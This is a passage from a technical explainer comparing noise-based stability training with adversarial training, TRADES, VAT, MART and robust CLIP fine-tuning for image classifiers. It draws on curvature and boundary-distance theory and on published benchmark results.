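A designer who measured the stability loss only on noisy copies would not detect this weakness, because that loss is close to zero. If the score is the gap between the two classes' logits, softmax gives the predicted class a probability of 0.62 for the clean input. The KL divergence between the clean prediction and a noisy one averages about 0.0001. For the adversarial copy, the probability of the original class falls to 0.22 and the divergence is 0.36, some 3,000 times as large.

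### Average curvature and the worst direction

Deep networks are not linear, but a similar comparison holds for changes small enough to approximate the KL divergence by the first terms of its Taylor series. When the change δ is zero, the divergence is at its minimum, so its slope there is zero, as *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) explains. The first term that matters is the second-order one:

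KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ≈ ½ · δᵀ F δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the divergence curves upwards in each direction around x. For a classifier it is

F = Σⱼ pⱼ(x) · ∇log pⱼ(x) · ∇log pⱼ(x)ᵀ

where the gradients are taken with respect to the input. The matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue λ that gives the curvature along it. A small step along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue changes the output a lot. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) therefore uses the eigenvalues to measure robustness direction by direction.

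Gaussian noise has the same average squared length, σ², along every eigenvector. The average stability loss is therefore

½ · σ² · (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) = ½ · σ² · tr(F)

where d is the number of input values and the trace, tr(F), is the sum of the eigenvalues. An adversary with an L2 budget of r spends all of it on the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and causes a divergence of

½ · r² · λ₁

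*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) uses this worst direction for training. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proposes a robustness measure based on the largest eigenvalue for whole datasets.

The comparison is fair if the adversary's perturbation has the typical length of the noise, r = σ√d. The divergence it causes is then d·λ₁ / tr(F) times the average divergence under noise. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of F divided by the average eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues were equal, the factor would be 1 and random noise would be as damaging as an attack.

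In a classifier, the eigenvalues of F are very unequal. With ten classes, the probabilities depend on only nine differences between logits, so F has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. For a CIFAR-10 image, at least 3,063 of the 3,072 directions have no curvature at this level of approximation. The largest eigenvalue is at least a ninth of the trace, so the factor is between 341 and 3,072. The linear example has a single non-zero eigenvalue, which puts it at the upper end. An adversary with an L-infinity budget may do somewhat less damage, since the worst direction may require large changes to a few pixels, which the budget rules out.

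Noise penalises the worst direction to some extent, because λ₁ is part of the trace. If training drove the average loss to exactly zero, the worst direction would become flat too. But training balances the stability loss against the task loss, and in the linear example the stability loss is 0.0001 and the task loss is 0.47. Multiplying α by several hundred would correct the imbalance, but it would take α far beyond the range of 0.001 to 1 that Zheng and colleagues searched. The designer could instead use stronger noise, but for the average loss to match the adversary's at a distance of 1.74, σ would have to be between 0.58 and 1.74 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would obscure the image and make the approximation unreliable.

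### How far away the boundary is

Instead of probabilities, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied distances to the decision boundary in *Robustness of classifiers*. They compared the distance from an image to the nearest point on the boundary with the distance along a randomly chosen line. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions, the second is typically about √d times the first.

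They also considered an attacker who can choose the worst change within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. In a linear classifier, the attacker can exploit only the part of the weight vector that lies in the subspace, which on average has a fraction m/d of the squared length. The boundary is then about √(d/m) times as far away as for an unrestricted attacker. If m is 1% of d, it is only about ten times as far away. Adversarial changes to photographs are often so small that changes ten times as large would still be hard to see, so removing 99% of the dimensions available to the attacker may give little protection.

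Extending this to networks requires a nearly flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measured flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it, taking the smallest such radius over both sides and all points. Their theorem requires this radius to be at least 5d/m times the distance to the boundary. For a purely random direction (m = 1) on a CIFAR-10 image, the radius must be more than 15,000 times that distance. In two-dimensional slices through the input space, they found one network's boundary flat enough to meet the condition when m was a thousandth of d. For a large photograph, a thousandth of d is still much greater than 1.

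The rule held well in practice, however. They tested four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images each and subspaces as small as 1% of the input space. At that size, the average distance to the boundary was 1.04 to 1.10 times the predicted distance. For the ImageNet networks, √d is about 400. One of these networks labelled a photograph of a cauliflower "artichoke" only after the random noise had become plainly visible, whereas the worst-case change was invisible. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi later derived bounds for other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise, in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (2018).

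A network with many inputs can therefore resist noise easily even when its images lie very close to the decision boundary, so a good score on noisy images is weak evidence that the boundary is far away.

### Errors in noise as a sign of adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that vulnerability to noise and to an adversary are two forms of the same problem, and that reducing one should reduce the other.

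Their argument also begins with a linear classifier, but it uses the error rate under noise. Suppose that noise of strength σ makes the classifier mislabel a fraction μ of the copies of an image. The L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where −Φ⁻¹(μ) is the number of standard deviations beyond which a normal distribution has a fraction μ of its probability. For an error rate of 1% it is 2.33, so noise of σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image at that strength is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. With only three input values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, nearer than the closest error. The gap comes from the number of dimensions.

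Ford and colleagues then tested whether real networks follow the formula. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise strength at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and they used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close to the original images as the networks' error rates under strong noise would suggest, and explaining them does not require a strangely shaped decision boundary.

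They also give a result that holds for any classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a fraction μ of the noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. The result makes robustness demanding under strong noise. At σ = 0.6, for example, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep errors more than 5 away from a typical noisy copy. A closely related formula gives a robustness guarantee for a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies at test time.

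### How both findings can be right

The two papers describe the same geometry, but Fawzi and colleagues compare the length of the noise with the length of the smallest successful attack, while Ford and colleagues infer the size of that attack from the error rate under noise. Their inference works only if the noise is strong enough to cause a measurable number of errors.

In the linear example, the boundary is 0.5 away. Noise with σ = 0.215 would cause errors in 1% of copies, and the formula would correctly return 0.5. At σ = 8/255, there would be no errors to count. If 10,000 noisy copies all keep their label, the true error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, so the formula can establish only that the boundary is at least 0.11 away. Safety from this adversary requires a distance of 1.74, and proving that with such weak noise would require showing that the error rate is below about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

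Strong noise would be more informative, but it is hard to train a network to withstand it. A boundary 1.74 away corresponds to an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.75. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with much weaker noise than that, and errors were still common:

| Noise in training and testing (σ) | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
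| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The networks learned to handle noise on the training images but not nearly so well on new ones.

Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improves adversarial robustness. It increased both the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error, with the larger effect on noise. Adversarial training also increased both, with the larger effect on distance. The improvement from noise training is compatible with a robust accuracy of 0.15%, because robust accuracy counts an image only if its nearest error lies outside the attacker's budget. One CIFAR-10 image in their paper had an adversarial error at an L2 distance of 0.159. The budget allows up to 1.74, so an attack on that image could succeed even if noise training tripled the distance.

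The link between the two kinds of robustness depends on decision boundaries being roughly flat, and MNIST is an exception. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstands small L-infinity changes, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to compare each pixel with a threshold, which works against small changes to every pixel but not against noise large enough to push pixels across the threshold.

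In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) question whether ordinary test errors and adversarial errors are alike. They built a visual task with a known boundary between the classes and nearly unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors lay near the true boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Noise can apparently be a much better defence than the CIFAR-10 result suggests, at least when training data are nearly unlimited and the task is simple enough to control, but natural images meet neither condition.

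### Scoring the same networks on both measures

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on random and worst-case perturbations, using 229 models and seven datasets. For random perturbations, it measured probabilistic robustness, the probability that a randomly perturbed copy of an image still gets the right label. It estimated this probability from 100 random copies of each test image and averaged it over the images that the network classified correctly without noise.

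The methods designed for random perturbations in this benchmark apply the label loss to noisy copies, so they are data augmentation without a stability loss. The simplest uses one random copy per image. CVaR training draws 20 copies and concentrates on those with the highest loss. A hybrid called AT-PR runs several PGD attacks to look for an adversarial example surrounded by as large a region of errors as possible, and trains on that example. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The random perturbations are uniform within an L-infinity radius, and the second attack is Carlini and Wagner's.

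| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner attack | Probabilistic robustness, radius 8/255 | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 33.45% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 46.53% | 47.39% | 99.68% | 95.46% |
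| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.83% | 49.46% | 49.18% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Training on uniform noise gave the network almost no protection against PGD, as with noise-based stability training in the earlier experiment. CVaR training appeared to help, but the second attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial training did well against both random noise and adversarial attacks. Its advantage under random noise was tiny at the training radius of 8/255 but large at nearly four times that radius. PRBench concludes that adversarial training generally also provides robustness to random perturbations, while the reverse is not true, and suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random perturbations.

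That conclusion partly depends on leaving misclassified images out of the random score. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both without noise and on a copy with random noise added. At a radius of 8/255, this share is 93.3% after training on uniform noise, 92.6% after ordinary training, and 83.5% after adversarial training. At a radius of 0.12, adversarial training does better than training on uniform noise, with 79.5% compared with 66.4%. But training on Gaussian noise gives 92.8% at the smaller radius and 79.6% at the larger one. If the only threat is random noise, training on suitable noise is at least as good as adversarial training on this network. It also took 3 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for adversarial training.

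The random measure is appropriate when nobody chooses the perturbation, as with sensor noise or dust on a lens, and a small risk of failure is acceptable. If a camera's noise causes an error in one frame out of 10,000, the designer can expect about 100 errors in a million frames and decide whether that is acceptable. The error rate must be measured on a realistic distribution of perturbations, since a score for uniform noise may not hold for rain or blur.

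The share of perturbations that cause errors matters much less against an attacker, who needs only one. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the network can keep trying random changes. After training on uniform noise, 5.1% of the correctly classified images in PRBench had an estimated error rate above 1% at a radius of 8/255. For those images, an attacker submitting randomly perturbed copies would need fewer than 100 attempts on average to cause an error.

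## What changes when an adversary chooses the perturbed copy?

Random noise rarely points in the direction that changes a network's output most. The obvious remedy is to run an attack during training and use the result as the perturbed copy. This takes much more computation, because the attack needs several passes through the network for every image and must be rerun whenever the weights change. The designer must also choose whether the training loss compares the network's output on the copy with the true label or with its output on the clean image.

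### Three objectives

Write L(x, y) for the label loss on an image x with true label y, and p(x) for the probabilities the network assigns to the classes. The three training objectives are then:

- Stability training with noise: L(x, y) + α · D( p(x), p(x′) ), where x′ is x plus Gaussian noise
- Adversarial training: max L(x′, y), over every x′ within ε of x
- TRADES: L(x, y) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ), over every x′ within ε of x

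TRADES has the same form as stability training, but replaces the noisy copy with the copy within the perturbation budget that changes the output most. Zhang and colleagues write the weight on the stability term as 1/λ rather than β. Adversarial training needs no separate term for the clean image, because the clean image is also within the budget and its loss can't exceed the worst-case loss.

Suppose a network gives fox, dog and cat the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a clean picture of a fox, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 on the worst perturbed copy. The label loss is 0.36 on the clean image and 1.20 on the copy, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.37. Adversarial training minimises the label loss on the copy, 1.20. TRADES minimises the clean label loss plus β times the divergence, which is 0.36 + 0.37 = 0.73 if β is 1, or 0.36 + 2.24 = 2.60 if β is 6, a value that Zhang and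 colleagues used in their main experiments. When β is 6, most of the loss comes from the divergence between the predictions.

### Training on the worst copy with its label

Mądry and colleagues treat adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the copy with the highest label loss, and the outer problem is to find weights that make that loss small. Each training step runs PGD from a random point within the budget, then updates the weights using the resulting copies and the original images' labels.

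This procedure treats the worst copy as fixed, even though it changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the loss at the exact worst copy also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks have kinks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. In the experiments, however, the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

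The method also depends on PGD finding copies with nearly the highest possible loss. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The resulting copies were far apart, but their losses were closely clustered, with no outliers. They acknowledge that an isolated copy with a much higher loss might still exist, but an attacker using gradients would have trouble finding it.

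Training against a weak attack can make a network look robust when it isn't. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM copies, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM test images, 90.3% of clean ones and 0.0% of those perturbed with PGD, a stronger attack. The network had learned to recognise FGSM copies because FGSM produces such a narrow range of them.

Adversarial training also needs a larger network than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, widening the layers tenfold raised natural accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy under PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

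### Finding the worst copy without a label

Takeru Miyato's group had combined a worst-case copy with a label-free penalty two years earlier, in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. Their penalty is the KL divergence between p(x) and p(x + r), where r is the change of L2 length at most ε that maximizes the divergence. They called the method virtual adversarial training, or VAT, because the network's prediction on the clean image replaces the label.

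For small changes, the worst direction is the eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix F with the largest eigenvalue. For a CIFAR-10 image F has more than nine million entries, and computing it for every image would be far too slow. VAT finds the direction by power iteration, which never writes the matrix out:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move a tiny distance ξ from x along d and compute the gradient of the divergence there.
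3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary, then take r = ε · d.

The gradient in step 2 is approximately ξFd. Multiplying d by F scales its component along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue grows relative to the others. With ten classes, at most nine eigenvalues are non-zero, so a single multiplication removes every component whose eigenvalue is zero. This helps explain why one round was enough in the experiments.

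VAT holds the clean prediction fixed when updating the weights and changes only the prediction on the perturbed copy. Miyato's group found that this generalised better than letting both predictions move.

They also compared VAT with a version that used random directions, on two artificial datasets with only 16 training points each in 100 dimensions. The classes formed two interlocking crescents in one dataset and two circles in the other. Random directions gave a sensible decision boundary for the crescents but not for the circles. VAT and adversarial training gave sensible boundaries for both, with much lower test error. The later paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, explains that smoothing all directions equally makes little sense if the output is sensitive in only a few.

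The aim in both papers was to reduce overfitting, especially when few images have labels, rather than to withstand attacks. The method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training, which is low by the standards of adversarial training.

### How TRADES works

TRADES uses a similar penalty to defend against adversarial inputs. The penalty's form follows from splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error. With two classes, every input X that counts towards boundary error has a copy X′ within the perturbation budget for which f(X)·f(X′) ≤ 0.

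Counting the inputs near the decision boundary gives no gradient to train on, so Zhang and colleagues replace the count with a smooth function φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative. One example is log₂(1 + exp(−a)), which equals 1 at a = 0. Every input X near the boundary has a perturbed copy X′ on or across it, where φ( f(X)·f(X′)/λ ) is at least 1. If we take the largest such value for each input and average over all inputs, the result is at least the boundary error. A label loss on the clean images bounds the natural error in a similar way, and adding the two gives the TRADES objective.

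Zhang and colleagues prove that no better bound of this type holds for every data distribution, but the bound can still be loose for a particular distribution. When they tested a classifier that separated ones from threes in MNIST, the bound was between 1.2% and 1.3%, while the robust error measured with PGD was about 0.6%.

With more than two classes, TRADES compares the two predictions by cross-entropy or KL divergence. The choice makes no difference to the attack, since the two differ only by the entropy of the clean prediction, which the copy cannot affect. On CIFAR-10, each training step goes as follows:

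1. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to every image in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the difference between the clean prediction and the copy's prediction, with respect to the copy's pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that increases the difference, and bring back any value that is more than 0.031 from its original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copy has moved ten times.
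5. Add the label loss on the clean images to β times the difference on the final copies, and update the weights to reduce the sum.

Without the noise in step 1, the attack would never start. When the copy equals the clean image, the difference between the predictions is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the copy would not move in any of the ten steps. A tiny shift is enough to avoid this, even though the gradient there is also tiny, because the update uses only the gradient's signs and moves each value by the full 0.007.

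Adversarial training uses a random start for a different reason. PGD could begin at the clean image, because the gradient of the label loss is usually not zero there, but starting from a new random point each time varies the copies that the network trains on.

### Images that the network already gets wrong

TRADES and adversarial training differ most on images that the network misclassifies. Suppose the network assigns a picture of a fox probabilities of 0.2 for fox, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for cat, and the perturbation budget allows the two copies in the table.

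| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of fox, dog, cat | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Label loss | 3.00 | 0.36 |
| KL divergence from the clean prediction | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Adversarial training selects copy A because it has the highest label loss, then raises the score for "fox" on that copy and lowers the score for "dog". TRADES selects copy B because its output differs most from the output for the original image. The network mistakes the original fox for a dog but classifies copy B correctly. To reduce the difference, TRADES lowers the score for "fox" on copy B and raises the score for "dog", which trains the network to repeat its mistake on that copy.

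Two other effects work against this. The label loss raises the score for "fox" on the clean image, and once the clean answer is right, the penalty spreads the right answer instead. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the penalty also moves the clean prediction towards the prediction for copy B, and so towards the truth. VAT lacks this second correction because it holds the clean prediction fixed.

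The problem comes from the derivation of TRADES. Boundary error includes only images that the network classifies correctly, but the penalty drops this condition because φ depends on the two scores and not on the label. The result is still a valid upper bound, but it also penalizes the network for every misclassified image near the boundary, even though these images already count in full as natural error.

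In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested how much misclassified images matter. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network adversarially until it classified 87% of its training images correctly. They then set aside the 13% it got wrong, along with an equally large group it got right, and retrained the network while treating one group or the other differently.

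Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during training greatly reduced robust accuracy, while doing the same with the correctly classified images hardly affected it. Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference. Adding a KL penalty to the label loss on the misclassified images improved robustness considerably, and adding it on the correctly classified images helped less. The misclassified images evidently need some perturbation, but the loss applied to them matters more than the strength of the attack.

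Wang and colleagues built these findings into a method called MART, which minimises

B( p(x′), y ) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · ( 1 − p_y(x) )

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the true class on the clean image, and λ is the weight of the penalty. B is the label loss on the copy plus a term, −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability the network gives any wrong class. This term grows quickly when the network is confident in a wrong answer. The last factor makes the penalty larger when the true class has a low probability on the clean image. It is 0.8 for the fox picture in the example and would be 0.05 for a picture whose true class had a probability of 0.95.

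MART enforces consistency most strongly where the clean prediction is wrong. This can still help because MART chooses its copy using the label loss, as adversarial training does, so it would pick copy A. The clean prediction is less wrong than the prediction on A, and moving the prediction on A towards it raises the probability of "fox" from 0.05 towards 0.2. This holds generally if the attack finds the true worst copy. The clean image is itself one of the candidates, so the worst copy can't give the true class a higher probability than the clean image does.

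### CIFAR-10 results from 2019 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. The model trained with the noise-based stability loss kept only 0.15% accuracy.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Natural error | Boundary error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 12.70% | 40.26% |
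| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 11.36% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 15.08% | 28.31% |

With β = 6, TRADES had a natural error rate 2.4 points higher than adversarial training and a boundary error rate 12 points lower. With β = 1, both rates were slightly lower than adversarial training's. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 reduced the accuracy of the β = 6 network only from 56.61% to 56.43%. A TRADES entry also won the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions and in which rival teams tried to fool each defence.

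Stability training and TRADES both penalise the difference between two outputs, and this penalty needs no label. Most of the gap between 0.15% and 56.61% must therefore come from using an adversarial copy instead of a noisy one, not from the form of the penalty. Some of it comes from the larger penalty weight in TRADES, since Zheng and colleagues had searched for weights no higher than 1.

To study the effect of the weight β, Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with ten values of β from 0.1 to 5. Some of the results are below.

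| β | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increases in β raised robust accuracy much more than they lowered natural accuracy. Between 0.1 and 1, the network gained 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lost 4.3 points of natural accuracy. Between 1 and 5, it gained 6.0 and lost 5.3, with the final step from 4 to 5 gaining 0.4 and losing 1.2. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same sweep raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The sweep covers only one method and two networks, so it cannot establish whether natural accuracy has to fall as robustness rises.

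The adversarial training baseline in Zhang and colleagues' comparison may have been weaker than it needed to be. Wang and colleagues later trained the same type of wide network and found that its robust accuracy peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, three quarters of the way through training, and then declined.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps: best | PGD, 20 steps: final | Carlini–Wagner attack: best |
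|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% |

With each method at its best, TRADES led adversarial training by 3.7 points under PGD, compared with the 9.6 points Zhang and colleagues had reported. Its lead was only 1.3 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the scores for the right and wrong classes. MART led TRADES by more than two points under both attacks. On ResNet-18 its lead was larger, with 55.57% accuracy under PGD compared with 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for adversarial training.

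Extra images helped more than any of these changes to the loss. RST labels new images with an ordinary network, then trains on everything with the TRADES loss. With 500,000 extra images, it reached 63.10% accuracy under PGD on a somewhat shallower network. MART reached 65.04% with the same images, but its natural accuracy was lower, at 86.30% compared with 89.70% for RST.

### Stability training with FGSM copies

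A stability loss can also use copies made by an attack that needs less computation. Laermann and colleagues made copies with FGSM and used them for data augmentation, stability training and adversarial training. For adversarial training, they used the loss proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues, which weights the label losses on the clean and attacked images equally. FGSM needs the true label to compute its gradient, so the label still influenced the choice of copy.

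Augmentation gave about the same results as ordinary training. Stability training improved accuracy at every attack strength. It did better than adversarial training against weak attacks, where adversarial training helped little or not at all, but worse against medium-strength attacks.

The comparison depended partly on the attack strength used to select the models. The best models were first chosen for attacks with ε = 0.001, roughly a quarter of one step on the 0–255 brightness scale. Selecting for ε = 0.1 instead made adversarial training better against medium and strong attacks and worse against weak ones, but hardly changed stability training. The usual budget of 8/255 is about 31 times the weak setting of 0.001, so stability training's advantage was against attacks that could change the image very little.

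Even stability training with Gaussian noise gave some protection against FGSM. This is consistent with its collapse under PGD, because FGSM takes only one step. Laermann and colleagues warn that resistance to FGSM is weak evidence of general adversarial robustness, and they present their result as a lead for further research. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM copies supports this warning.

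### From ten classes to image encoders

Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) report in *THAT* that training with the TRADES penalty was unstable and did not converge on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes compared with CIFAR-10's ten. They offer two reasons: the proof that the bound is tight covers only two classes, and the KL divergence adds up a term for every class, so hundreds of classes with tiny probabilities can outweigh the few that matter. The smallest probabilities on the perturbed copy have an especially large effect because they are the denominator q in p log(p/q).

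The second reason is only partly convincing, because each term is also multiplied by the clean probability p. If the unlikely classes together have 1% of the probability, they contribute little unless the attack reduces their probabilities enormously. But they could dominate early in training, when a network with 1,000 classes still spreads its probability widely.

Wu and colleagues' alternative compares internal features instead of class probabilities. A frozen network, trained beforehand without labels, turns the clean image into a list of 128 numbers, v. The network in training turns the attacked copy into a similar list, u. The loss is small when u is closer to v than to the features vⱼ of other images:

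−log [ exp(u·v/τ) / ( exp(u·v/τ) + Σⱼ exp(u·vⱼ/τ) ) ]

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches. Wu and colleagues added this loss to a label loss on the attacked copy. On ImageNet, adding it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 50.8% to 53.3%, and its accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD from 37.7% to 39.6%. The attack succeeded only if the model predicted one particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder for an attacker to achieve than just any wrong label.

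The label loss can be left out altogether when the goal is a general-purpose image encoder. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, has an encoder that turns images into embeddings that other programs can compare with text or pass to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to make this encoder robust, called FARE, in *Robust CLIP*. It starts with a copy of the encoder φ and trains it to minimise

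max ‖ φ(x′) − φ₀(x) ‖², over every x′ within ε of x

where φ₀ is the original encoder, whose weights stay fixed. FARE is therefore a stability loss with an adversarial copy and no task loss. Even without a task loss, the encoder cannot satisfy the penalty by giving every image the same output, because the target, φ₀(x), differs from image to image and never moves. The frozen target also keeps clean embeddings close to the originals, so that programs built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining.

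The drawback is that FARE also preserves the original encoder's mistakes. If CLIP places a picture of a fox among the dogs, the training target for the clean image and every perturbed copy is among the dogs too. Sim-CLIP, a successor from the same year, doesn't use a frozen original and instead compares the clean and attacked embeddings from the encoder being trained. Without a frozen target, the encoder could match the two by giving every image the same output, so Sim-CLIP blocks the gradient through one of the embeddings to prevent this.

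Fine-tuning a large encoder takes much less compute than training it from scratch, but generating attacks accounts for most of the compute that remains. Zhao and Bagchi (2025) measured this in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* by fine-tuning a Swin transformer, a modern image network, on Caltech256, a labeled collection of photographs of everyday objects. On one A100 GPU, 40 epochs took 2.26 hours without attacks and 13.50 hours with a seven-step PGD attack. Updating only the final layer took 0.71 hours without attacks and 11.98 hours with them, because computing the attacks still involved the whole network.

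A one-step attack would save most of that time, but when training starts from scratch it often causes catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks while still withstanding the one-step attack. Zhao and Bagchi found that this did not happen in fine-tuning at the usual budgets. Across several datasets, FGSM took about a quarter as long as PGD, and its robust accuracy was on average 0.39 points lower at a budget of 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. Catastrophic overfitting became a problem at 16/255 when the whole network could change, but it did not appear even at 32/255 when only the final layer could.

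These networks were already robust before fine-tuning, which probably explains much of the stability. An ordinary CLIP encoder does not start out robust, so the savings may not carry over to FARE. Zhao and Bagchi also measured robustness with ten steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

### Robust accuracy and training cost in 2026

The older results come from different networks, training schedules and attacks. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) removed most of these differences by using more than twenty methods to train the same small networks, with the same code and no extra images, and attacking the trained networks with AutoAttack. They focused on fast methods that use one attack step per update, with multi-step PGD training as the reference. The benchmark omits TRADES but includes NuAT, which they classify as output-consistency regularization, the family that includes stability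 losses. It also includes LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

The table gives averages over three runs. Training times are for CIFAR-10, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Training time | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
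|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min | 26.6% | 19.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the best label-based method, which compares the perturbed copy with the label, is within half a point of the consistency method, which compares it with the clean output. Weight averaging, a routine addition that uses a running average of the network's weights as the final model, made far more difference. It improved PGD training by 6.2 points and added about a minute to the training time.

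The consistency method takes about two fifths as long as PGD training. But NuAT did poorly with more classes. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was little more than half that of PGD training with weight averaging. Wu and colleagues had similar trouble with TRADES on ImageNet, though the two methods use different penalties and the causes may differ. LIET matched the best PGD training on all three datasets in 33% to 40% of the time.

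One-step methods can also fail unpredictably. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. Anyone using such a method needs to test the finished network with a strong attack, since a good result from one run does not guarantee a good result from the next.

The benchmark also gives reason to doubt small leads in the older comparisons. Under 20 steps of PGD, LIET scored 1.8 points higher than PGD training with weight averaging, at 56.1% to 54.3%, but under AutoAttack it trailed by half a point. A lead of two or three points under PGD, such as MART's over TRADES on the wide network, could therefore disappear under a stronger attack. The gap between adversarial copies and random noise is far too large to disappear this way.

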